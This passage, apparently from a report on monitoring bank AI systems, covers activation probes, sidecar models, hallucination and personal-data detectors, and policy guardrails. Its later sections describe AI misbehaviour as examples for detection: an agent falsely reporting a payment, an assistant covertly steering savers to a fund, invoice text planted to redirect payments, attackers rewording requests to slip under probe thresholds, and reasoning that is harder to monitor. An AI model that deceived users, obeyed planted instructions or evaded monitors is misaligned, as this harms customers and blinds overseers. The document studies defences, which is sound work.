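The rewritten rule, however, contains the entire language model. A full pass through an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and a linear probe on one layer adds about 8,000. A text filter has to redo the relevant part of the model's work or learn a shortcut from examples. The activations hold no new information about the text, but they can greatly reduce the computation needed to extract the existing information.

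In the Rakuten project, Goodfire prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find personal data and got an F1 score of 51%, while a probe on the same model scored 96%. Both methods worked from the same text, so the difference lay in how well each extracted the information. A compact text classifier rivalled Goodfire's probe, which is consistent with this explanation.

Gao therefore warns that when a probe beats one text filter, a stronger filter might still perform as well as the probe. The result does not show that the probe found a hidden intention. It also does not show that the probe is cheaper or needs fewer examples, unless the researchers gave both methods equal resources or compared them at several training set sizes.

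### What a sidecar can recognise

The argument is less reassuring for a rented model, because the ideal text-based rule requires the main model's parameters, which the bank doesn't have. A sidecar produces its own activations from the same text, using a different calculation, $g(O)$.

A probe on the sidecar can detect properties of the text itself, such as an account number, the topic of a message, an abusive tone or an instruction hidden in an attached email, because these don't depend on which model reads the text. For such properties, the sidecar also gives the bank a stable system to probe, since the bank decides when to change it, even if the vendor replaces the main model.

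A probe on a sidecar model cannot read the main model's internal state. Suppose a customer asks about the early repayment charge on a mortgage, and Claude answers that there isn't one. A probe on a Llama sidecar can detect that the reply states a fact about a mortgage, but not whether Claude's answer came from the mortgage terms or was a guess. A probe trained to detect missing knowledge would measure Llama's knowledge, which may differ from Claude's.

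The bank could give the sidecar the mortgage terms and train a probe to spot replies that contradict them. This would be a useful check, but it would assess Claude's answer without access to Claude's internal state. The bank could also train a sidecar probe on Claude's past mistakes to predict new ones. The probe might learn that Claude often answers questions about fees incorrectly. Because it would be predicting from the type of question, it would give the same warning whether or not Claude had the right document, unless the text showed the difference.

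A sidecar also loses some of the speed advantage of an activation monitor. It can score the customer's message while the main model is still working, but it can score the reply only after the text arrives, so a payment instruction would have to wait for the sidecar as it would for a text filter.

A small sidecar model also can't always process everything the main model can. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra accepts images and has a context window of about a million tokens. Llama 3.1 8B accepts only text and has a context window of about 128,000 tokens. If a customer uploads a photograph of a passport, a probe on Llama will miss it unless other software first extracts the text. Splitting a long document into pieces works for finding account numbers, but the probe may then miss a problem that depends on two distant passages.

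### Hidden prompts and hidden reasoning

The zero in Gao's formula holds only if $O$ includes everything the model used. If the model also read a hidden input $H$, its activation is $f_\theta(O, H)$, which can contain information that the visible text does not. Gao requires researchers to declare any input they leave out of $O$.

Suppose a customer asks which of two savings accounts pays more, and the assistant replies "Account A". In its hidden reasoning, the model usually compares the two rates, but one time in ten it fails to find them and guesses, and the reply reads the same either way. A filter that receives only the question and reply can't detect the guesses better than chance, however large it is, and neither can a sidecar. A probe on the main model might, because the activations could contain up to 0.47 bits of information about whether the model guessed, while the visible text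 contains none.

A bank that hosts its own model can avoid this by storing the reasoning and showing it to the text filter, so that Gao's limit applies again. A bank that rents its model can give a sidecar the standing instructions it wrote, but not the main model's full reasoning, because OpenAI returns reasoning in encrypted form and Anthropic offers summaries of Claude's through its native interface. The bank also can't give the sidecar any instructions the vendor has added.

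Hidden text can also distort research. If an experiment lets the main model reason at length, then compares a probe on that model with a filter that sees only the final answer, the probe may do better because the filter lacks the reasoning. A bank that hosts the model would have the reasoning, so a fair comparison for that bank should give it to the filter. Withholding the reasoning is realistic for a bank that rents the model, but that bank can't use a probe.

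Even full access to a model's written reasoning may not be enough to monitor it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than earlier models'. This strengthens the case for also reading activations, although it does not show that a probe would catch what the written reasoning leaves out.

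### Whether vendors should give access

The customers' case begins with the mismatch between a bank's risks and a vendor's policies. A bank wants to detect unsupported statements about its own products, or payments its customers didn't authorise, at a false-alarm rate its staff can handle. The vendor has the activations but not the bank's examples or rules. Cao (2026), in *Anthropic cracks Claude's black box open. Banks may benefit*, suggests that Anthropic's research into how Claude processes information could be relevant to how banks govern AI. But a bank investigating a disputed conversation would need a reading from that conversation, because general findings about Claude would not show what happened inside the model at the time.

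Vendors have reasons to refuse. The most obvious is that competitors could learn more from a model's activations than from its text, which would help them imitate it. Vendors already guard their models' reasoning, which reveals less than activations do. OpenAI encrypts it, and Anthropic has a classifier that blocks attempts to extract Claude's summarised thinking. Attackers could also use probe scores to reword a harmful request until its score fell below the threshold.

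The volume of data is a weaker objection, because the vendor could run the bank's probe on its own computers and return a single score instead of sending the activations. One layer's activation for one token of Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 8 kilobytes, roughly two thousand times as much as the token's text. Khatri notes that the research tool NNsight can already run users' code against the internals of models on remote machines.

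Returning only scores would not by itself remove the risk of imitation. A customer could submit a probe with a weight of 1 on one number in the activation and 0 on the rest, and its score would reveal that number. With 4,096 such probes, the customer could recover the whole activation at that layer. To prevent this, a vendor could limit each customer to a few probes and return only whether the score crossed the threshold.

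Under this arrangement, the bank would also have to give the vendor its labelled examples, which the vendor would run through the model to train the probe. For fraud or personal data, these examples are among the records a bank is least willing to share. The bank could send synthetic examples instead, but the probe might then learn their writing style rather than the content it is meant to detect.

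## Flagging answers the model cannot support

A model's guess can read exactly like a well-founded answer, so for a bank that can read its model's activations, monitoring them is a promising way to detect unfounded answers. Engineers call these answers hallucinations, but the word covers several different failures, and some are easier to detect from activations than others.

### Three meanings of hallucination

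"Hallucination" can mean a false statement, a statement that the supplied documents do not support, or a guess. Suppose a customer asks about a mortgage's early repayment charge, which is 2%. An answer of 1% is false. Any figure, even 2%, is unsupported if the documents never mention the charge. A plausible number is a guess if the model knows nothing about the charge.

These failures often occur together, but not always. A guess can be right, and an answer copied faithfully from an out-of-date leaflet is false even though the leaflet supports it. If the documents omit the 2% charge, a model may still state it correctly from its training data, but the answer is unsupported.

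Activations are a natural place to look for signs of guessing, because guessing is something the model does. They can also reflect whether the documents support an answer, since the model has processed both, although a text filter with the same documents can check this too. Whether the answer is true depends on the world, and activations cannot show that a regulator changed a deadline last week if the model has not seen the change. A probe can detect false statements only if the model produces them differently from true ones.

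Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, gave two models 12,293 factual prompts, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's access to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. A large change meant the model was relying on something it had learned about the subject, such as Obama's association with Chicago, while a small change meant the answer had little to do with the subject and was closer to a guess.

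On Llama 3 8B, a probe separated guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but managed only 0.69 for errors based on learned associations. The probability the model gave its answer also worked well for guesses, with an AUROC of 0.86, but was no better than chance for association errors, at 0.49. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

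Association errors made up about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects but only about 1% on the least popular. A bank's probe may therefore catch an invented figure for an obscure fund more easily than a familiar but wrong figure for a famous company.

### Barclays' retrieval trigger

In 2025, Tatsat and Shater proposed a detector that needs no examples of wrong answers. They used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with a sparse autoencoder that produces 16,384 features. From these they selected two with finance-related labels. Feature 15857 responds to financial terms, and feature 15354 to financial news and companies. The software adds up the two features' activations for an output and divides by the total for all features:

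$$S = \frac{a_{15857} + a_{15354}}{\sum_k a_k}$$

If $S$ is below 20%, the software searches a database of financial documents, including company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the model answers again using the results.

Tatsat and Shater demonstrated this with a question about the deadlines for Form 8-K, which US companies file to report major events. The model first answered that companies typically have four business days. The score was below 20%, so the software retrieved documents. The second answer gave the same deadline, added special rules for certain items and the consequences of filing late, and cited an SEC rule. That answer is more useful because a reader can check it. But the first answer already gave the general deadline, so the example does not show the trigger catching an error.

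The score measures how much of the model's activity concerns finance, not whether its answer is true. A wrong answer, such as "ten business days", could activate the finance features as strongly as a correct one. The score also depends on everything else the model is processing. The average activations that Tatsat and Shater list for the two finance features add up to 12.6. If the total for all features were 50, the score would be 25%. If the answer also discussed places and dates and the total rose to 70, the score would fall to 18% and trigger retrieval, even though the finance features' activations had not changed.

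Tatsat and Shater chose the 20% threshold for illustration and reported no error rate. According to Oren Bochman's notes on an April 2026 talk, Tatsat still presented the approach as early-stage and said its thresholds needed calibration. An unnecessary search uses few resources, so a crude trigger may do no harm, but the bank could also run a search for every question about regulation instead of using a trigger.

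### Probes trained on labelled errors

Builders can instead choose features by how well they distinguish known errors from good answers. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for statements that the supplied documents do not support. Its detector, RAGLens, takes each feature's highest value in the answer, keeps the features that best predict human annotators' labels, and adds up a learned contribution from each. One feature it uses in Llama 3.1 8B responds to unsupported numbers and dates, such as a person's age when the source doesn't give one.

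RAGLens reached AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.88 on answers from Llama 2 7B in two benchmarks, while the best earlier method reached 0.75 and 0.79. Its performance on new data depended heavily on the training examples. A version trained on a mixture of summaries, question answering and text written from data scored 0.80 on the AggreFact benchmark, but one trained on AggreFact scored 0.53 on the mixture, barely better than chance.

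Xiong and colleagues also used the alarms to help the model revise its answers. Human reviewers found unsupported content in 71% of 45 sampled original answers. The share fell to 62% when the researchers told the model only that its answer had a problem, and to 56% when they also showed it which words were suspect.

When there are no documents to check against, a probe can look for invented details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and citations in long answers and label each as supported or not. They then trained probes to score every token as the model writes. For a stronger version, they also trained adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model, which improve detection in most tests but can change what the model writes.

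The team compared the probes with three scores computed from the model's outputs. Two use token probabilities, and the third, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. The table shows the share of errors in Llama 3.3 70B's answers that each method caught at a 10% false-positive rate.

| Test | Best output-based score | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
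|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 55% | 86% | 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 43% | 69% | 65% |

The probes did well on medicine and mathematics without any training on those subjects. But the linear probe lost its lead on trivia with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where it caught 76% of wrong answers and a score based on token probabilities caught 86%.

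Obeso and colleagues do not consider the probes reliable enough for production. In a long answer with 40 names and dates, four of them invented, the stronger probe would catch about three and raise about four false alarms. Some of the measured mistakes may come from wrong labels, since the labelling system found only 81% of the errors the researchers planted and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. In another test, the software stopped an answer whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. The remaining answers were meaningfully more reliable only at thresholds that also stopped about half of the correct ones.

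Banks that rent their models could detect many invented details with a sidecar, a separate model that reads the rented model's answers. When a probe on one model read another model's answers, its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's answers, so the probes seem to rely mostly on signs of invention that different models can recognise. They did worse on answers from larger models, possibly because the smaller model did not know the facts. *InterpDetect* (2025) reports similar success in checking answers against documents, using a sidecar with only 0.6 billion parameters to assess larger models' answers.

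### Output confidence and repeated sampling

Token probabilities take almost no extra compute to use, so a probe is worth building only if it outperforms them. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra et al., 2026) compared the two on 500 trivia questions. Each probe read activations from one layer at one of five positions, ranging from just before the answer to its first few tokens. The token-probability score was the probability the model assigned to its own answer, adjusted for length.

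| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia 160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia 410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. The largest gap in the table is 0.101, for Pythia 6.9B, although the paper's text gives it as 0.157.

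Roy and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs. They took the difference between the average activations for wrong and correct answers and added it to or subtracted it from the activation just before the answer began. They tried six strengths on each of the seven models, and none of the wrong answers became correct.

The experiment covered only simple steering at one position, so other methods might work. The test was also demanding, because steering cannot supply a fact the model never learned. A more modest goal is to make the model decline to answer. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to refuse questions it had guessed at, it refused 82% of new ones, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it to refuse association errors produced a refusal rate of only 33%. For now,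 a bank should expect to respond to an alarm with retrieval or human review rather than by changing the activations directly.

Across a wider range of tasks, access to internal states helps only if the detector uses them well. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets. On Llama 3.2 3B, methods using internal states, probabilities or only text each had an average AUROC of 0.66, but individual internal-state methods ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

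The best internal-state methods often scored highest. On answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote from retrieved documents, the best internal-state method reached 0.80, compared with 0.73 for the best method using probabilities. On mathematics problems with Qwen3 14B, a score computed from five repeated answers reached 0.83, slightly more than any internal-state method. However, the model must write every answer several times for repeated sampling, and Li and colleagues found that the extra computation did not always improve detection.

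### Flagging before the answer begins

Roy and colleagues still see a use for probes in flagging risky questions before the model starts writing. The software could then retrieve documents before answering, or send the question to a person. A confidence score for the whole answer isn't available at that stage, but the model's probabilities for the first token are, and they did not compare the probe with those probabilities alone.

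The paper's evidence for this early signal is weak. In two of the seven models, the probe was significantly more accurate before the answer than at the last position tested. Only one of these results remains significant after correcting for seven tests. Even in the five larger models, the AUROC before the answer was only 0.60 to 0.66.

A better training method gives a stronger early signal. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, start from the fact that a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Labelling the question "right" or "wrong" after one attempt hides this. They instead sampled ten answers to each training question and trained the probe to predict the share that were wrong:

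$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} Z_j$$

Here $Z_j$ is 1 if answer $j$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the model gets six of the ten right, the target is 0.4.

On SQuAD, a set of questions with short answers, this raised an attention probe's AUROC from 0.73 to 0.78 for Gemma 4 E2B, but only from 0.852 to 0.857 for Qwen3.5 9B. The best method that read the answer still beat the best early probe by 0.005 to 0.11 on SQuAD, and by up to 0.14 on questions that require combining several facts. The early probe takes little compute to run, but building it requires ten graded answers for every training question.

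### Tests on financial filings

The most direct test for a bank is in *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026). Wang had three models calculate figures such as growth rates and ratios from excerpts of company filings. About 6,100 of the questions came from FinQA, a benchmark written by financial analysts, and 1,138 came from a second benchmark, TAT-QA.

Each model answered once, and Wang then sampled eight more answers to measure its confidence. The original answer counted as confident if all eight agreed with it. On FinQA, between 15% and 23% of confident answers were wrong, depending on the model. Repeated sampling cannot catch these errors, because the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

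Wang's probe takes activations from a layer two thirds of the way up the model and averages them over the whole answer. The output-based scores used for comparison were token probabilities and the model's own judgement of whether its answer was true. The table shows AUROCs on FinQA.

| Model | All answers: eight resamples | All answers: probe | Confident answers: best output score | Confident answers: probe |
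|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

Resampling worked best for Llama, which often changed its answer when it was wrong. Qwen repeated most of its mistakes, so the probe was much more useful for Qwen. The probe's advantage was largest when the model found the right numbers but miscalculated, or got the sign wrong, such as by reporting a loss as a gain.

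The usual baseline of 0.5 is too low for these AUROCs. In a smaller test, a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights reached 0.625 by using surface features of the text. Some of the success of probes on trained models may therefore come from recognising which questions are hard.

Wang's results seem to conflict with those of Roy and colleagues, whose confidence scores beat their probes. But Wang's task required calculations from a document, while Roy and colleagues' required recalling trivia. Wang also averaged activations over the whole answer and had about twelve times as many questions. Obeso and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, with token probabilities doing much better on short trivia answers than on long ones. A bank could reasonably start with token probabilities for short factual answers and a probe for long answers or calculations.

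Suppose Qwen answers 1,000 questions like those in FinQA and gets about 300 wrong. If employees can review 200 answers, they would find about 60 errors by choosing at random, 111 by choosing the answers Qwen rates least likely to be true, and 135 by using the probe's scores. That is a useful improvement, but about 165 wrong answers would still go out unreviewed. For Llama, the probe did no better than a trained combination of output-based scores.

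The probes did not transfer well between the two financial benchmarks. Training on one and testing on the other lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16, and the probes then typically did worse than output-based scores. A bank would need new labelled examples for each task, though it can produce these with little effort where software can check the model's answers against known figures.

Wang did not compare the probes with detectors that read the answer and the filing. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (2025) tested several of these detectors on GPT-4o's answers to FinQA questions and found that a language-model judge and a scoring tool called TLM detected errors best. *FinGround* (2026), another text-based method, checks each claim in an answer against retrieved evidence. Without a direct comparison, a bank cannot tell whether a probe would catch errors that these checks miss.

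*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports that detectors do worse on longer texts in PHANTOM, a benchmark built from annual reports and other SEC filings. Wang excluded excerpts longer than 2,800 tokens and tested only numerical answers, so Wang's results do not show how well a probe would work on a written summary of an entire annual report.

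## Flagging personal data and breaches of company policy

The evidence of personal data and policy breaches is usually in the text itself, so a monitor loses little by running on a sidecar. Text filters benefit just as much from this evidence, so they are a stronger alternative to activation monitors here than they are for detecting guesses.

### Rakuten's filter

Rakuten wanted to keep customers' names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from reaching the outside companies whose models its AI agents use, according to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*. Rakuten and Goodfire began working together in 2024. Rakuten needed a filter that handled English and Japanese, was inexpensive to run on every message and missed very little personal data.

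Goodfire trained the filter on messages written by a language model, without access to Rakuten's live data. It could not use real messages because doing so would have exposed the data the filter was meant to protect.

The filter splits each message into chunks of up to 128 tokens, because activations tend to grow larger in long texts, which can cause a probe to make errors. In the tests, neighbouring chunks shared 32 tokens, so an address of that length or less always appeared whole in at least one chunk. Llama 3.1 8B, the sidecar, processes each chunk, and a sparse autoencoder converts every token's activation at layer 12 into 32,768 features. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, then uses these features to label the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.

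This probe's F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% for prompting Llama directly. Two larger models from 2025, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1, did about as well as the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much to run and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much. Goodfire's customer page gives 15 times for GPT-5 Mini.

An F1 score does not show how much personal data got through. If a set of messages contains 1,000 pieces of personal data, a filter with an F1 of 96% might find them all but raise 83 false alarms, or it might miss 77 and raise none. Rakuten cared most about misses, so the detection rate matters more than F1, and on that measure another method was competitive with the probe.

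Goodfire compared the probe with its own compact text classifier, a DeBERTa model fine-tuned (trained further) on synthetic examples. It counted an exact match when a method marked exactly the right tokens, and a partial match when it marked at least half of them as personal data of any kind. The classifier did as well as the probe on exact matches and better on partial ones. Goodfire nevertheless advertises "best-in-class recall" on its customer page.

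The measure a company should use depends on what its software does after marking tokens. If it deletes only those tokens, a partial match may leave a house number or half a surname in the message. If it withholds the whole message, a partial match is enough, and DeBERTa was the better choice.

Goodfire's strongest reply is that adding a probe leaves the existing ones unchanged, whereas teaching a fine-tuned model to find passport numbers could make it worse at finding names. This would help a bank that must retest every control it changes, but a company with one fixed list of personal data types would gain little from it.

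The show notes to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a February 2026 podcast interview with two Goodfire employees, described the system as in production. A search in December 2026 found no later account and no figures from daily use. Goodfire may be growing less committed to sparse autoencoders, since the same notes list personal data among the tasks where they sometimes do worse than raw activations. Cammarata also argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a Goodfire essay from October 2026, that researchers can study networks without the method.

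All the performance figures come from Goodfire, which sells this kind of work, and its customer. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in early 2026, and The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November that OpenAI had considered buying it for several times as much. But Goodfire published the unflattering DeBERTa result, which is some reason to trust the other figures.

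A bank could not copy the filter unchanged, because some requests need the personal data. For example, an assistant cannot pay a landlord without the account number. The bank's software could replace the number with a placeholder before sending the message to a vendor's model, then restore it when making the payment.

### Barclays' loan-text flag

Biased language is harder to define than a phone number. In their 2025 paper, Tatsat and Shater demonstrated a flag for bias in loan applications. They invented sentences showing bias about gender, marital status or ethnicity, and noted which SAE features responded strongly. For any new text, the software then computes a bias ratio:

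$$\text{bias ratio} = \frac{\text{active features on the bias list}}{\text{all active features}}$$

If 200 features are active and 73 of them are on the list, the ratio is 0.365. The software flags the text for review when the ratio passes a threshold. Tatsat and Shater showed the results for five texts, abridged here.

| Loan text | Bias ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single mother with irregular income, so high risk | 0.405 | Flagged |
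| Men in this age group repay more responsibly than women | 0.395 | Flagged |
| Denied because female entrepreneurs often default | 0.364 | Flagged |
| Stable job and good credit score, approval recommended | 0.283 | Approved |
| Assessed on income and debt-to-income ratio | 0.250 | Approved |

All five results are right, and any threshold between 0.283 and 0.364 would produce them. Tatsat and Shater do not state which threshold they used. The margin is narrow, and even the plainest sentence about income and debt scores 0.250, meaning that a quarter of its active features are on the bias list. The list therefore probably includes features that respond to lending in general.

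A more serious problem is that all three biased texts mention gender and neither harmless text does, so a detector that only searched for words such as "mother" and "female" would get the same five results. A more informative test would include a sentence like "The applicant is a single mother with a steady income, approval recommended", which mentions gender without holding it against the applicant.

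Five sentences are also far too few to establish an error rate. A detector that catches only half of all biased texts would catch all three biased ones here one time in eight, and one that flags half of all harmless texts would leave both harmless ones unflagged one time in four. If Tatsat and Shater chose the threshold after seeing the scores, the result is even weaker evidence, because random scores would rank the three biased texts highest one time in ten.

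To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 1%, a bank would need to see about 300 harmless texts pass without a single false alarm, since

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$$

Those texts would have to come from real loan files. An error rate is specific to the texts it was measured on, and sentences invented to be obviously biased or neutral leave out the doubtful cases that are common in real files. For example, a loan officer might write "recently back from a career break", and a reviewer would need the rest of the file to judge whether that was fair.

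Even an accurate language flag would not detect every biased decision. A lender could reject women more often than equally qualified men while every note mentioned only income. Detecting this bias requires comparing the decisions.

### From a written policy to labelled examples

Suppose a bank forbids its assistant to give investment advice that the bank isn't licensed to give. Before training a probe to detect breaches of this rule, someone has to compile example replies and label each one "allowed" or "breach". Most of the difficulty is in deciding which replies count as breaches.

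*Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at the financial data company Bloomberg, offers a starting taxonomy of 14 risk categories for investment and trading firms, including leaks of confidential information, market abuse and personal data. It defines financial advice to include answers about whether to buy, sell or hold an investment, as well as rankings and price forecasts. It leaves the exact wording to each firm because the wording depends on the product and the country.

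The bank's compliance staff might then label invented replies like these.

| Assistant's reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "An index fund holds the shares in an index." | Allowed | States a general fact |
| "You retire in five years, so move half your savings into bonds." | Breach | Recommends a specific action |
| "I can't tell you whether to sell your shares, but an adviser can." | Allowed | Mentions selling but declines to advise |
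| "Most people your age choose our growth fund." | Unclear | May imply a recommendation |

The third reply is a hard negative. The fourth reveals a gap in the policy that compliance staff need to close before anyone trains a detector. Gehrmann and colleagues had at least three trained people label most of their examples and used the majority label. If such reviewers often disagree, the written rule probably needs more work.

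The bank must also decide whether to monitor questions or answers. Gehrmann and colleagues treat "Should I buy SPY today?" as a risky input (SPY is a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index). But the customer breaks no rule by asking, so any breach would be in the assistant's reply. The bank could use a probe trained on questions to route the customer to a human adviser, but it would need one trained on replies to detect a breach.

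### Rules built from concepts

If each policy has its own probe, every change to a policy requires new examples and a new probe. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan et al., 2026) proposes training detectors for simpler concepts and combining them using written rules. One of its rules flags a tax scam when the model both makes a threat and discusses taxation, since either can be harmless alone.

GPT-4.1 wrote about 300 short texts for each of 23 concepts. The monitored model was then asked to revise each text while thinking about the concept, and its activations were recorded as it wrote. A small neural network learned to recognise all the concepts from these activations. This method produced more accurate detectors than having the model only read the texts.

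In this style, the bank's rule might be

$$\text{specific investment} \land (\text{advise buying} \lor \text{advise selling} \lor \text{advise holding})$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". If the bank later obtained a licence to advise on bonds, compliance staff could add "and not bonds". They would not have to retrain anything, provided a detector for bonds already existed. Each alarm would also show which concepts triggered it and at which words, so a reviewer could check it quickly.

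The rule's weakness is that it checks only whether the concepts are present, not how they relate. In most of their experiments, Rozenfeld and colleagues counted a concept as present if it appeared anywhere in the conversation. An assistant that recommends buying travel insurance in one reply and describes a particular fund in another could therefore trigger the investment rule. Checking a shorter stretch of the conversation would prevent this but could miss advice spread over several replies.

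Rozenfeld and colleagues also define a score for rules that require several concepts at once, so that a company can adjust the threshold. With $k$ required concepts, each detected with probability $p_i$, the score is

$$S = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_k)^{1/k}$$

The paper argues that the score falls sharply if any concept is missing, but it falls less when a rule has more concepts. With one concept at 0.95 and another at 0.10, the score is 0.31. With four at 0.95 and a fifth at 0.10, it is 0.61, even though the fifth is almost certainly absent, so a bank would need a separate threshold for each rule.

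In tests with Mistral 7B on nine kinds of misuse, GAVEL caught between 86% and 100% of the harmful conversations. It flagged at most 4% of harmless conversations on related subjects, while a plain classifier trained directly on the same kinds of misuse flagged 7% on average. On two collections of ordinary conversations, GAVEL flagged 8.8% and 0.8%, and the classifier flagged 3% and none. Combining concepts therefore reduced false alarms on borderline cases but increased them on everyday chat, which is most of what a bank's assistant would see.

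These figures may be optimistic, because GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the nine sets of test conversations. Rozenfeld and colleagues also built a tool that drafts concepts, rules and training texts from a plain-language description. Its detectors caught between 76% and 98% of harmful texts in other researchers' data, but the team reported no false-positive rates for these detectors. Compliance staff would still have to test the tool's drafts.

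GPT-4, reading only the text, did about as well as GAVEL on the nine kinds of misuse. But it struggled with election propaganda, flagging 30% of the harmless conversations when given the definitions behind GAVEL's rules and none without them. GAVEL's election rule covers any content about electoral politics, including neutral voter guides, so its broad wording may have caused the false positives.

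GAVEL outperformed GPT-4 on a subtler task, detecting when an assistant secretly promoted a medical service while pretending to give unbiased advice. GAVEL detected 73% of 250 such conversations and GPT-4 detected 24%, with false-positive rates of 1% and zero respectively. A bank might face the same problem if its assistant quietly steered savers towards the bank's own funds. This is one synthetic test, though, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might detect many more.

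### Text guardrails for finance

General-purpose text filters do badly on financial policies. Gehrmann and colleagues tested four open filters on 10,400 inputs people wrote to try to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. Annotators judged 5,898 of these unsafe. The researchers ran each filter with its standard instructions and again with instructions expanded to cover the financial taxonomy. They measured false alarms on 649 ordinary business questions.

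| Filter | Caught, standard | False alarms, standard | Caught, expanded | False alarms, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 0.0% | 2% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 0.2% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 0.5% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 0.0% | 35% | 32.8% |

Almost all of the guardrails tested missed "Should I buy SPY today?" The exception was ShieldGemma with expanded instructions, which caught 73% of requests for financial advice or help with transactions but also flagged a third of ordinary business questions. Only 10 of the 10,400 inputs were discriminatory, too few to fill the gap left by the Barclays example.

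Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that the filters failed because their developers had trained them on other risks, such as violence and hate speech, and that a longer prompt could not make up for this. If so, the results are evidence against using filters that haven't been trained for finance, but they don't show how well a text filter would do after training on financial examples.

In *A Guardrail Framework for Sensitive Financial Information Protection*, Yekrangi, Chatbri and colleagues (2026) at the Bank of New York drew up a taxonomy of sensitive financial information, generated synthetic examples and trained a model called GARD to check the inputs and outputs of AI systems. GARD detected 98% of the sensitive cases. Commercial filters from OpenAI and Microsoft rarely raised false alarms but missed far more sensitive cases.

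The comparison somewhat favors GARD, because it was trained on the bank's own categories and the commercial filters are general products. The 98% detection rate also does not show how many harmless messages GARD would flag in live use. Still, the results for GARD and DeBERTa both suggest that a text filter trained for the task can detect sensitive data well.

### When to use text instead

A bank may not need a language model to find data with a fixed format. Payment card numbers and international bank account numbers contain check digits, so a few lines of code can find most of them and reject most random strings of digits. A small fine-tuned text model is a sensible first choice for names and addresses, which have no check digits, especially if the bank rents its main model and would otherwise have to run a sidecar.

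A large language model that reads the text is a reasonable choice for policies that require judgement, if traffic is light enough that the cost is acceptable. The bank can give the model the written policy directly and change the wording the same day, although it should retest the false-positive rate after each change.

Activation monitors are more attractive when a bank already hosts a model and has many policies to enforce. They are also worth testing on conduct that looks innocent in the text, such as covert promotion. None of these studies compares a probe with a text classifier trained on the same examples of a financial policy. A bank can make that comparison by training both on one labelled set and testing them on its own traffic, much as Goodfire did with DeBERTa for Rakuten.

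## Flagging deception and risky actions by AI agents

Deception and manipulation are greater risks for a bank once an agent can make payments or trades. These terms cover at least four problems, and a probe trained to detect one may be useless for detecting the others.

| Problem | Example | Tests with probes |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceives its user | An agent reports that a payment went through when it failed | Many |
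| The model manipulates a customer | An assistant steers savers towards one fund while claiming to be neutral | A few, all on synthetic cases |
| Someone manipulates the model | An invoice contains text telling the agent to pay a different account | Several, including simulated banking tasks |
| Someone manipulates a market through the model | A trader has an agent place large orders and cancel them to move a price | None of the studies below |

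Deception and risky actions can occur separately. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may truthfully report that it paid the attacker's account. An agent that helps a trader manipulate a share price may never lie to anyone, and the evidence is a pattern of orders over hours or days, which a probe on one conversation is poorly suited to detect. The closest test to market manipulation involves insider trading, or trading on confidential information, and the probe had to detect the model's lies about the trade, not the trade itself.

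### Lies and misleading reports

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B using pairs of examples that contained the same simple fact, but one example told the model to pretend to be honest and the other told it to pretend to be deceptive. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would learn the effect of the instruction, not whether the finished sentence was true.

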